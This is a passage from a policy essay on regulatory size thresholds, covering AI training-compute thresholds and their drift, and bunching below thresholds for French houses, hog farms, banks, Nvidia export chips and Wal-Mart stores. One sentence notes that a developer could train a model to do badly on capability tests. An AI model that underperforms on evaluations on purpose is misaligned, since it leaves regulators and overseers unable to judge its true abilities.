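The step from compute to loss is the most reliable. Researchers have found **scaling laws**, formulas that predict how far loss will fall as developers increase compute, data and parameters together. These patterns in past results may not continue, but they have been regular enough for companies to plan expensive training runs around them.

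The relationship between loss and capabilities is less regular. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3. Smaller versions could hardly add or multiply, and performance then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from how people score the tests. If only exact answers count, a model that is steadily getting closer scores zero until it suddenly passes. The Institute replies that exact answers are often what matters, as when a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't. On either account, regulators can't tell from a smooth fall in loss when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

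The last step, from capabilities to risk, depends on much besides the model. Heim and Koessler argue that a more capable model is riskier because people can misuse it for more dangerous purposes and more people will rely on it for important things. But the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and the engineers who fix those flaws. The risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well prepared their targets are.

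The correlation between compute and risk weakens with each imperfect step between them. Suppose each of the three steps had a correlation of 0.8, which would be strong, and the errors at each step were unrelated. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they illustrate how Heim and Koessler can accept all three steps and still call compute a "very crude proxy".

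Supporters of training-compute thresholds defend them because the alternatives are worse for a first check. Developers can remove parameters from a finished model without making it much less capable, so a limit on parameters would be easy to avoid. Capability tests are closer to risk, but a developer can choose easy tests or train a model to do badly on them, and failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Reducing training compute while using the same methods usually makes the model less capable.

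Heim and Koessler also disagree with the EU about which compute to count. They would count only pre-training compute, because the scaling laws describe pre-training and later improvements use relatively little compute. But those improvements can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin, instead of trying to count them all.

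### Hooker's objection

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that existing thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Better training data, better training methods and new model designs can raise a model's abilities without more compute. Hooker also complained that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number.

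Part of Hooker's evidence comes from a public ranking of language models, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In about two years, the average of the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from 39 percent to 77 percent. Small models also overtook much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

This comparison exaggerates the problem for compute thresholds, because the compute formula counts training tokens as well as parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. The formula gives about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. A weaker form of Hooker's point still holds, since the better model used less compute. Both models are also below 10²⁵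 FLOP, so the example doesn't show a dangerous model escaping the rules.

Under a compute threshold, two models with the same training compute count as equally risky, even if only one developer has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests. Multilingual models tend to need extra compute for each language, so a threshold may burden a developer for serving more people. Some harms, including toxic text and the leaking of private information from training data, grow with model size even among models well below any threshold.

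Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes much of the same case to policymakers. It compares compute thresholds with those for low birth weight in medicine and for obstacles near airports, where the measured quantity has a clear and well-documented relationship to harm. Cohere develops AI models, and Hooker led its research lab at the time. The paper relies heavily on Hooker's essay, so it adds little independent evidence.

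Defenders mostly reply that Hooker asks too much of thresholds. Heim and Koessler say that the essay neglects their role as a filter. Transformer argues that dropping compute thresholds in favour of direct testing would mean running expensive evaluations on thousands of models that almost certainly pose no catastrophic risk. It also argues that new dangers should appear first in the models that use the most compute, because the most capable language models had always been the ones that used the most. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that an error does little harm when the only duty is to register a model with the government. It accepts that rules forbidding certain uses of a model would need more careful cost-benefit analysis, but says that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well.

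These replies are convincing about harmless models above the threshold, but less so about dangerous models below it, which a filter never picks out. Whether the replies work for those models depends mainly on Transformer's claim that danger appears first in the largest models. If the claim is right, regulators can at least learn about a new danger from a covered model before smaller ones pose it. The time they then have depends on how quickly the compute needed to build such a model falls.

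### Measuring capability separately from compute

To see whether compute still predicts capability, researchers need a measure of capability that does not already include compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, and the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, so raw scores are hard to compare.

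The researchers assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. When C equals D, the model scores 50 percent. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. On the resulting scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 in its strongest setting has 2.65. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 a year, so GPT-5 was roughly a year's progress ahead of GPT-4.5.

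Capability is still broadly associated with training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that more compute allows developers to train larger models on more data, which improves performance across many tasks, and that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. But data quality and training methods have improved over the same period, so the association does not show how much of the improvement in capability came from compute. Individual models also depart from the trend. GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024 as a small and cheap model, scores 1.66, slightly above the original GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

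A single capability score also leaves out differences that matter for risk. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that combines text and images. So two models with the same overall score, and even the same compute, may differ in how much they help someone write malicious software.

### How fast a threshold drifts

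Researchers call the capability that a developer gets from a given amount of training compute **algorithmic efficiency**. As it improves, developers can reach an old level of capability with less compute. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today will need

10²⁵ / gᵗ FLOP

after t years. With g = 3, two years reduce the requirement ninefold, to about 1.1 × 10²⁴. With g = 6, they reduce it 36-fold, to 2.8 × 10²³.

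Published estimates of g vary considerably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. The Institute for Law & AI cites research in which better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5 a year. These figures may not be independent, since the first two rely on research from 2024. Ho and colleagues got somewhat higher estimates from their capability scale. One of their methods, which they call quite unreliable, gave estimates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

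The table shows how much compute a capability that first needed 10²⁵ FLOP would require later.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²² |

The same calculation applies to the 10²⁶ threshold that American states adopted from the executive order of October 2023. At g = 3, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when the order was issued would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in October 2026, far below the state thresholds and also below the EU's. At g = 2, it would need 1.3 × 10²⁵, still above the EU's threshold.

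Efficiency may not improve as smoothly as the formula suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated the total gain over about a decade at 3,360-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in earlier work. Spread evenly over ten years, these gains are about 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold a year. But most of the gain in the new estimate came from developers replacing the LSTM, an older type of language model, with the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A change in the balance between parameters and data accounted for most of the rest. The gains also depended on the size of the training run. A threshold lowered by a fixed percentage each year could therefore be too strict for several years and then, after one invention, much too lenient.

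Cheaper hardware, by contrast, allows more developers to afford a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP without changing what such a model can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models while also missing more models with capabilities that once required training above the threshold.

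How much it matters that a threshold misses a model depends on whether the harm is absolute or relative. California's law aims at catastrophic incidents. A model that can help cause one can still do so after its rivals have overtaken it, unless society's defences have improved. Because defences can improve, Heim and Koessler say that efficiency sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. Hospitals, software companies and governments may learn to cope with an ability that was alarming when it first appeared. The EU's standard for high-impact capabilities is relative, so a model that matches the leaders of three years ago may no longer meet it, in which case the threshold should exclude it.

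### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how far a capable model can be below the EU's threshold. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Counting all 671 billion parameters would overstate the training compute at 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The lower figure relies on DeepSeek's own published numbers, and a full count under the EU's rules might add some compute for later training and synthetic data, but the total would have to triple to reach the threshold.

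Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released five months before DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed other openly available models while using less than a tenth as much compute as Llama. Average progress can't explain that gap, because even at g = 6, five months would reduce the necessary compute only by about half. Most of the difference must come from the choices the two companies made, such as DeepSeek's use of a small share of the parameters for each token. At any one time, developers may therefore differ in efficiency by as much as two years of average progress at g = 3.

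Llama 3.1 405B is therefore above the EU's threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is below it, although the Commission could still designate V3. Kimi K2, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released in July 2025, is also an open model below the threshold. It uses 32 billion parameters per token and was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, for an estimated 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

GPT-5 is a harder test for the American thresholds because it was one of the most capable models in the world when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, and less than 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI has not disclosed either model's training compute, so the estimate has wide margins of error. Epoch attributed the decrease to OpenAI putting more of its effort into post-training, and expected later models to use more compute again.

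If the estimate is right, GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was about a year's progress ahead on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built. (The scale and the compute estimate both come from researchers at Epoch.) A threshold of 10²⁶ could then have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. Transformer argued before GPT-5 came out that new dangers appear first in the models with the most compute, and this case counts against that argument. It does not fully refute it, because OpenAI still had access to enormous amounts of compute, and a single reversal is compatible with a strong general trend. But a regulator who watched only the largest model could have missed a new ability that appeared first in a model trained with less compute.

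### Small biological models

Some AI models do one narrow scientific job, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such tools help researchers develop medicines, but some people worry that similar ones could help design dangerous viruses or toxins. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says one limit of governing AI through compute is that some specialised models need little compute but have dangerous capabilities.

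Heim and Koessler report that biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. They also say that data quality matters much more for these tools, and that researchers have not established reliable scaling laws for them. Training compute is therefore a weak indicator of what these tools can do. A small model trained on carefully chosen data about dangerous viruses could pose more risk than a much larger one trained on harmless proteins.

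The one attempt at a separate threshold, the 10²³ operations in the American executive order, illustrates the difficulty. Hooker reported in 2024 that the protein model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it sixfold and that many others were within a factor of ten of it. These models did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones, which suggests that the threshold was too low. It also covered only models trained primarily on biological-sequence data, so it could miss others with relevant abilities. Hooker's examples were Galactica, a science model from Meta, and a version of Llama that other developers had adapted for proteins. Both could model biological sequences, but neither had been trained mainly on them, so probably only the general threshold of 10²⁶ would have applied.

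A lower threshold would bring in many university and company laboratories, and Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds made sense for these tools at all. Since President Trump revoked the order, no law with a training-compute threshold has had a separate one for biology. A model that works only with proteins does not count as a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act or as a foundation model under the American state laws, however much compute its developer uses.

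## Staying just below the line

The last section took the size of each shop or model as given, but people choose that size, and many know where the threshold is when they do.

### Who shrinks

Suppose a rule costs a builder a fixed amount, F, for any house larger than z* square metres. The builder wants a house of z square metres, which is above the threshold. The builder can build it and pay F, or shrink it to exactly z* and pay nothing. A size in between makes no sense, because the builder would give up space and still have to pay.

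Shrinking has a cost too. The first square metre the builder gives up hardly matters, since it was barely worth its price to begin with, but each further metre is a bigger loss than the one before. A simple formula with this pattern is

loss = (k/2)(z − z*)²

where k describes how quickly the loss grows. The builder shrinks the house if this loss is less than F, which is true for every preferred size up to

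z* + √(2F/k).

If k is €100 and F is €20,000, the square root is 20, so everyone who wanted a house up to 20 square metres above the threshold builds at the threshold instead. With a threshold of 170 square metres, a builder who wanted 180 loses €5,000 by shrinking the house but saves €20,000. A builder who wanted 200 would lose €45,000 by shrinking, so they build the larger house and pay the €20,000.

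The model therefore predicts a cluster of houses at 170 square metres and a gap between 170 and 190. The predicted gap grows more slowly than the cost of complying. If F rises fourfold, to €80,000, the gap only doubles, to 40 square metres.

In practice, the gap just above a threshold is never completely empty. Some people would have done what the rule requires anyway, so they have no reason to stay below the threshold, and others don't know about it or can't easily change their plans. To measure bunching, researchers must estimate how many units of each size there would have been without the rule. They usually do this by fitting a smooth curve to the counts at sizes further from the threshold, or by looking at years when the threshold was somewhere else.

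### The French architect rule

Since 1977, French law has required people to hire an architect if they build a house above a certain size. The official aim was to ensure a minimum quality of housing and preserve the character of neighbourhoods. The threshold started at 250 square metres and fell to 170 in October 1979 and 150 in March 2017. Only individuals building a home to live in or rent out can use the exemption for smaller houses, so companies need an architect whatever the size. *Regulating housing quality* (Levy, 2023), a preliminary draft, uses records of building permits across France since 1973 to study how people responded to the threshold.

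The bunching moved with the threshold. In 1976, before the law, there was none. By 1978 houses were bunching just below 250 square metres, and by 1980 just below 170. After the 2017 change, the bunching below 170 disappeared and houses began to bunch below 150 instead. Houses built by companies showed no bunching. Other explanations, such as a preference for round numbers or the dimensions of standard materials, are unlikely because they would affect companies too and would not change when the law did.

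Between 2007 and 2011, French households got permits for about 27,000 new houses of 168 or 169 square metres. Levy puts the bunching at close to thirteen times the density expected without the rule, but elsewhere in the draft, thirteen is the ratio of houses in those two sizes to houses of 171 or 172 square metres. That ratio exaggerates the response, because the rule also reduced the number of houses just above the threshold. The estimate for the 150-square-metre threshold is easier to interpret. Levy compared 2018 and 2019 with earlier years, when 150 square metres had no legal significance, and found about six times the expected number of houses in the two sizes just below it.

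With the threshold at 170 square metres, there were unusually few houses between 170 and about 200 square metres, so some households probably gave up as much as 30 square metres to avoid hiring an architect.

Average building costs were about 8 percent higher just above the threshold than just below it. Levy also puts the difference at about €125 per square metre on a base of €1,250, or around €21,000 for a house of 170 square metres. This isn't a clean estimate of what the rule costs, because households above the threshold tended to be older and to have better-paid occupations, and they may have wanted more expensive houses anyway. Their land also cost 15 to 20 percent more, which an architect's fee cannot explain. A compliance cost of roughly this size is still plausible, because French architects usually charge between 5 and 12 percent of construction costs. The wait between approval and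 the start of work was also about 22 days longer above the threshold.

In 2012 the French government kept the threshold at 170 square metres but changed how floor area was measured. Officials had measured from the outside of the external walls, so thicker insulation used up some of the permitted space. To encourage insulation, the government had them measure from the inside. This made the same house about 10 percent smaller on paper, so the 170 square metre threshold now equalled about 185 to 190 under the old definition. A second test, based on the building's footprint, made the change less generous for single-storey houses. Bunching decreased, as one would expect, because fewer people want a house that large. According to a written question in the Assemblée nationale (*Question écrite n° 55277*), an official review then recommended lowering the threshold to 150 square metres. The government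 did so in 2017.

After that, about 6,000 homes a year were built at 140 to 150 square metres instead of 150 to 170. Levy estimates that close to 2 percent of new homes lost around a tenth of their living space. The people who stayed below the threshold were more often young or on lower incomes. Their houses were more likely to have a garage or garden shed, which may be a way to gain space that the official measure leaves out. A separate rule on extensions makes it harder to add the missing rooms later. These households ended up with a smaller house and no architect, so the rule did not improve the quality of their homes.

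### Hog farms and banks

A household that builds a smaller house to avoid having to hire an architect does little harm to its neighbours, but a farm just below a size threshold still pollutes almost as much as one just above it.

In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its manure rules for large livestock farms. For farms that fatten pigs to market weight, the threshold was 2,500 animals. Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, found that farms adjusted their size to avoid regulation, mainly by entering the industry just below the threshold. Their summary for the US Department of Agriculture, *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff* (2012), reports that the distribution of farm sizes was smooth around 2,500 animals in 2002 but had a sharp break there by 2007.

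About 8 percent of farms that were near the threshold and would otherwise have been covered stayed below it. Among new farms the share was 10.5 percent, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012). It also reports that around 20 percent of such farms avoided the rules in Ohio and Missouri, compared with less than 3 percent in Nebraska and Wisconsin. The study could not attribute these differences to any particular requirement because each state interprets and enforces the federal rules itself.

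The higher rate among new farms fits the notch model. A farmer who has already paid for barns for 3,000 pigs loses a lot by leaving some of the space empty, while one still drawing up plans can build smaller barns. In the model, the established farmer has a larger k and so shrinks the farm over a narrower range.

Some farms would be just below the threshold even without the rule, because a standard American hog barn holds about 1,200 animals and two full barns hold 2,400. The change in the number of these farms between 2002 and 2007 is therefore better evidence of the rule's effect than the number in 2007, although some farmers may have adopted the standard barn in those years for other reasons.

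*Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) linked records of hog farms in Iowa to pollution monitors downstream. It found that the 2003 rules reduced ammonia levels by 6 to 8 percentage points downstream of the large farms they covered. Pollution rose downstream of medium-sized farms, which were exempt and had grown in number relative to large ones, and the rules had little discernible effect on water quality overall. In Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025), Chen attributed the growth in smaller farms to the rules, saying that they had encouraged people to enter the industry below the threshold. How much of the growth the rules caused is harder to establish than the change in pollution.

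Banks are an example of regulated units that grow continuously. In 1995 American regulators gave banks with less than $250 million in assets a lighter review under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods. Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, found that banks bunched below $250 million from 1996 to 2004, but not before the reform. Banks did not bunch at $150 million or $350 million, which had no legal significance. Those slightly below the threshold when the reform arrived slowed their asset growth by 4.4 percentage points. They also rejected more loan applications from the neighbourhoods the law was meant to help, and other banks did not make up for these rejections.

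In 2005 regulators added a threshold at $1 billion, with a lighter review for banks below it. Cespedes and colleagues found no bunching there. One possible reason is that much of the cost of a full review comes from setting up the necessary systems and reports, which happens only once. Banks approaching $1 billion would already have paid that cost, so they had little to gain by staying below the threshold. But the banks that bunched below $250 million also made more profitable loans, which fits a continuing cost better. The researchers could not settle the question.

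### What the model predicts for training runs

AI developers can also shrink a training run to avoid a threshold. The formula used for houses doesn't suit the resulting loss, because houses near a threshold differ by only a few square metres, while training runs differ by large factors. Suppose that the cost of a run is proportional to its compute, and that each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the model's value. The value of a model trained with C operations is then v × ln C plus a constant, where ln is the natural logarithm and v describes how much the developer gains from more compute.

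At the developer's preferred size, a little more compute would cost exactly as much as it is worth. It follows that the whole run costs v, counting anything the developer could have earned by using the chips for something else. If the developer divides the compute by r, it loses v × ln r in value and saves v × (1 − 1/r) in costs. The net loss is

v(ln r − 1 + 1/r).

The table uses an invented compliance cost of $20 million. The last column shows how far above the threshold a run can be before the developer prefers to comply.

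| v | Net loss from halving the run | Developer shrinks runs up to |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $3.9 million | 6.3 times the threshold |
| $100 million | $19 million | 2.0 times the threshold |
| $1 billion | $193 million | 1.23 times the threshold |

A developer with $1 billion at stake would lose far more by halving a run than the $20 million it would save, so it would shrink only runs slightly above the threshold. A developer with $20 million at stake would cut a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁵. If real costs are similar, the companies that train the largest models will rarely shrink them, and bunching will come mostly from smaller developers. This is somewhat reassuring for a regulator who worries most about the largest models, but less so if the smaller developers use more efficient methods.

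The incentive to shrink a run also grows as computing gets cheaper, because a run near a fixed threshold then costs less while the compliance cost stays the same. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of a run at $7 million at the EU's threshold and $70 million at the American one. If those estimates held and computing were the only cost of a run, a compliance cost of $20 million would lead developers to shrink runs of up to 4.2 times the EU's threshold, but only up to 1.8 times the American one.

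The evidence from hog farms and banks suggests two points about AI developers. A developer plans each large training run from the beginning, like a farmer who has not yet built any barns, so it can adjust the run's size fairly easily. But much of the cost of complying may come only once. A company that has written a safety framework and hired evaluators for one model can reuse much of that work for the next, so it has less reason to keep the next one small. The developers most likely to shrink a run are therefore those that have never been above the threshold.

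EU developers also gain less from staying just below the threshold than French households do, because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it is capable enough. And since the Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by up to 30 percent, a developer slightly above the threshold could choose assumptions that put its estimate slightly below. Reported figures would then bunch just below the threshold even if nobody had trained a smaller model.

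### Looking for bunching among AI models

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. Around mid-2025 the list had 33 models, and Epoch had compute estimates for 25 of them. Six of those estimates were between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, including those for Inflection-2, Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. If developers had been avoiding the threshold, there should have been few models just above it.

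This is weak evidence against bunching, because the EU's duties did not apply until August 2025. Developers who planned their runs before then may not have known what the duties would cost, and some may never have intended to offer their models in Europe.

It is harder to tell whether there were unusually many models just below the threshold. Epoch names another 22 models that it thinks were probably below 10²⁵ but cannot rule out. They are on the list because information about them is poor, and their true compute could be well below the threshold, so they don't establish that models cluster there. A few models are known to be fairly close to it, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 7.9 × 10²⁴ and the largest of Meta's first Llama 3 models at 6.3 × 10²⁴. These figures are not evidence that the developers stopped training early because of the law.

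Epoch's list has no estimate between 6.4 × 10²⁵, for GPT-4.5, and 1.5 × 10²⁶, for Claude Opus 4, which leaves a gap on both sides of the 10²⁶ threshold. The Claude Opus 4 figure is speculative, and Epoch's range for it runs from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. GPT-5 was probably below 10²⁶ too, though apparently for technical reasons.

When a developer does not publish enough information, Epoch estimates a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates are so rough that they would hide most bunching if it existed. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could easily appear at 4.3 × 10²⁴ or 2.1 × 10²⁵. In the test, the method put Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold,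 although its actual compute was below it. Levy, by contrast, had floor areas to the nearest square metre.

There are also too few models to tell whether developers stay just below the line. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) finds a historical median of three models a year that used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run. The first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Even among the 70 notable models of 2023, Epoch could estimate compute for only 44.

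Suppose that, without any rule, ten models would be just above a threshold and ten just below it. If developers avoided the threshold at the same rate as the hog farms, about 8 percent, less than one model would move below it on average. Chance alone typically changes a count of ten by about three, so a shift that small would be undetectable. If half of the ten moved down instead, the shift might be visible, provided the compute figures were accurate.

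The data should improve if models above 10²⁵ FLOP become as common as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts. The Commission will receive compute figures for models above the threshold, but developers don't have to notify it of models below. It could therefore see a gap just above the threshold without seeing the matching cluster below it. To find the cluster, it would have to ask developers for the technical documentation of their smaller models.

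### Chips built to fit export limits

Computer chips are a much clearer case of companies designing AI products to fit a threshold. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. The links matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The rules blocked Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia made versions with slower links for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600, and the chip was otherwise much the same.

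For many purposes the difference was small. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, its efficient 2024 model, on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 American officials dropped the link-speed test and based the limits on a chip's total computing performance and its performance relative to its size, which blocked the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly than the H100 but has fast memory. This is useful for running a finished model because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly.

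The next limits, in April 2025, covered memory. The government began to require permits for the H20 and for any chip with equivalent memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read from its memory) or links, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition for China's AI* (2025). The limits also affected a rival chip, AMD's MI308. heise online's *Cat and mouse* reported that Nvidia was already planning a replacement for the H20 with a different type of memory. Nvidia did not publish full specifications for that replacement, the RTX 6000D, but Tom's Hardware put its memory bandwidth at about 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the limit of 1,400.

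This bunching is recognisable without a statistical model because Nvidia sold similar chips elsewhere without the reductions, which shows what it would have offered without the limits. For example, the RTX 5090D, a graphics card for China, had the same amount of memory as the ordinary RTX 5090 but was rated about 29 percent lower, at 2,375 trillion AI operations per second instead of 3,352, according to HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions*.

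The notch model also explains why Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay below the limit. Nvidia could lose the whole Chinese market for a chip above the limit, so F was very large. The loss from shrinking was modest because Nvidia could reduce the one feature the limit measured and keep most of the others. Nvidia also paid for each redesign once and could then sell many thousands of chips, whereas a household that shrinks its house saves one architect's fee.

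The limits made the chips worse, as intended. A chip with a link speed just below the limit is less useful for large training runs, just as a smaller shop attracts less traffic. But officials evidently thought the redesigned chips were still too useful, since they rewrote the limits twice to cover them. Until each revision took effect, Chinese companies could buy the redesigned chips legally.

Frequent changes are also expensive for a company that has designed a product to comply. Notebookcheck reports that Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion of inventory because of the restrictions. China's own internet regulator also banned the RTX 6000D to encourage the use of Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D squeaks ahead of RTX 5090D in Geekbench OpenCL*. Demand had already been weak, partly because buyers could get a faster and cheaper card on the grey market.

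## Splitting one project into several small ones

A builder can stay below a threshold by splitting a project instead of shrinking it, which can preserve nearly all of the project but requires building a few things twice. This duplication costs about the same whether the project is slightly too large or far too large, so splitting appeals most to people who want to go well above the threshold and would lose a lot by shrinking. In 2005, Wal-Mart tried splitting a project in Dunkirk, a small town in Calvert County, Maryland.

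### Two stores in Dunkirk

Calvert County was largely rural and had 84,000 people. Bay Weekly (2004), a local newspaper, reported that county officials wanted to limit traffic, support local business and keep the towns looking harmonious. They could not do this by excluding a particular company. David Hale, the president of the county board, explained that the law could not allow Target while keeping out Wal-Mart.

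On 10 August 2004 the county commissioners instead capped stores at 120,000 square feet in the town of Prince Frederick, 75,000 in Dunkirk and two other towns, and 25,000 in the rest of the county. The commissioners reasoned that massive stores would draw shoppers from beyond the local area and overburden county roads (Mitchell, 2004, *Maryland County Mandates Smaller Stores*). The caps stopped Wal-Mart from doubling its 97,000-square-foot store in Prince Frederick and from building a supercentre in Dunkirk.

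By March 2005 Wal-Mart had a new plan for Dunkirk, a store of 74,998 square feet next to a garden centre of 22,689. Together they would cover 97,687 square feet, 30 percent over the cap and slightly more than the existing store in Prince Frederick. Each building would have its own entrance, utilities, bathrooms and cash registers, according to Progressive Grocer's *Size Doesn't Seem to Matter for Wal-Mart*. A Wal-Mart manager said the company had never before planned two adjacent stores in response to a size restriction, but would probably consider doing so elsewhere.

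The law's wording allowed this because the county had capped the size of a store without saying when two buildings count as one store. The separate entrances and cash registers supported Wal-Mart's claim that there were two stores, but they would have made little difference to traffic, since many customers would presumably have visited both buildings in one trip.

Wal-Mart insisted that officials could do nothing to stop the project. According to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Wal-Mart Tries to Skirt Maryland Size Cap Law* (2005), the commissioners replied that the project violated the intent of the law and asked the planning board to suspend approval while the county attorney reviewed it. The planning commission postponed the project indefinitely. Chain Store Age's *Wal-Mart Proposes Two Stores for One Limit* noted that the delay could give the commissioners time to close the loophole.

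In May 2005 Wal-Mart dropped the garden centre and said it would apply to build only the 74,998-square-foot store. A company spokesperson called this a response to the public outcry. According to *Wal-Mart Drops Plan to Build Two Stores to Avoid Size Cap*, a report by Sprawl-Busters, which campaigns against large chain stores, the developer told the Washington Post that Wal-Mart had grown impatient with the county and preferred a 75,000-square-foot store to none. Voice of America reported that the company wanted to avoid a legal battle and planned to revisit the issue in five years. These explanations are compatible, because the opposition encouraged the county to delay, and the delay and the risk of a lawsuit made the garden centre less attractive.

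No court ruled on whether the two buildings were one store, so the case set no precedent. The county kept its cap because residents objected loudly and officials were willing to hold up the permit. A town without organised opposition might have got both buildings.

### Adding the parts together

Warner, New Hampshire, had dealt with the problem four years earlier. In March 2001 it limited each shop to 20,000 square feet and all retail buildings on one lot to a combined 40,000, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Store Size Cap*. A retailer could still put two full-sized shops side by side, but not three. Powell, Ohio, limits a single store to 10,000 square feet and a shopping centre with several tenants to 65,000, so a group of small shops can fill a site that one chain store cannot. Hailey, Idaho, defines a retail establishment to include one that occupies several buildings,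 which would have covered Wal-Mart's plan.

Under France's aggregation rule for houses, officials count an extension together with the existing house when they apply the 150-square-metre threshold for requiring an architect. A household that builds 145 square metres without an architect therefore needs one if it later wants to add 30. Without this rule, the threshold would mostly delay larger houses, and fewer households would have to settle permanently for the smaller ones described in the last section.

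An aggregation rule has to define when two parts count as one project. Common ownership is an obvious test. A bill in Philadelphia would have counted adjacent stores as one based on shared management control, among other factors. But a retailer could lease its garden centre to another company, and officials would then have to study contracts to find out who really controlled it.

A **same-site** test such as Warner's avoids that question because it applies to everything on the lot, whoever owns it. But owners can redraw lots. The Town of Warner's *Zoning Ordinances* (1969), as currently amended, define a lot as a piece of land separated from others on a survey map or by a description of its boundaries, for sale, lease, building or any other reason. A retailer who divided the land might therefore get two lots, each with its own limit of 40,000 square feet.

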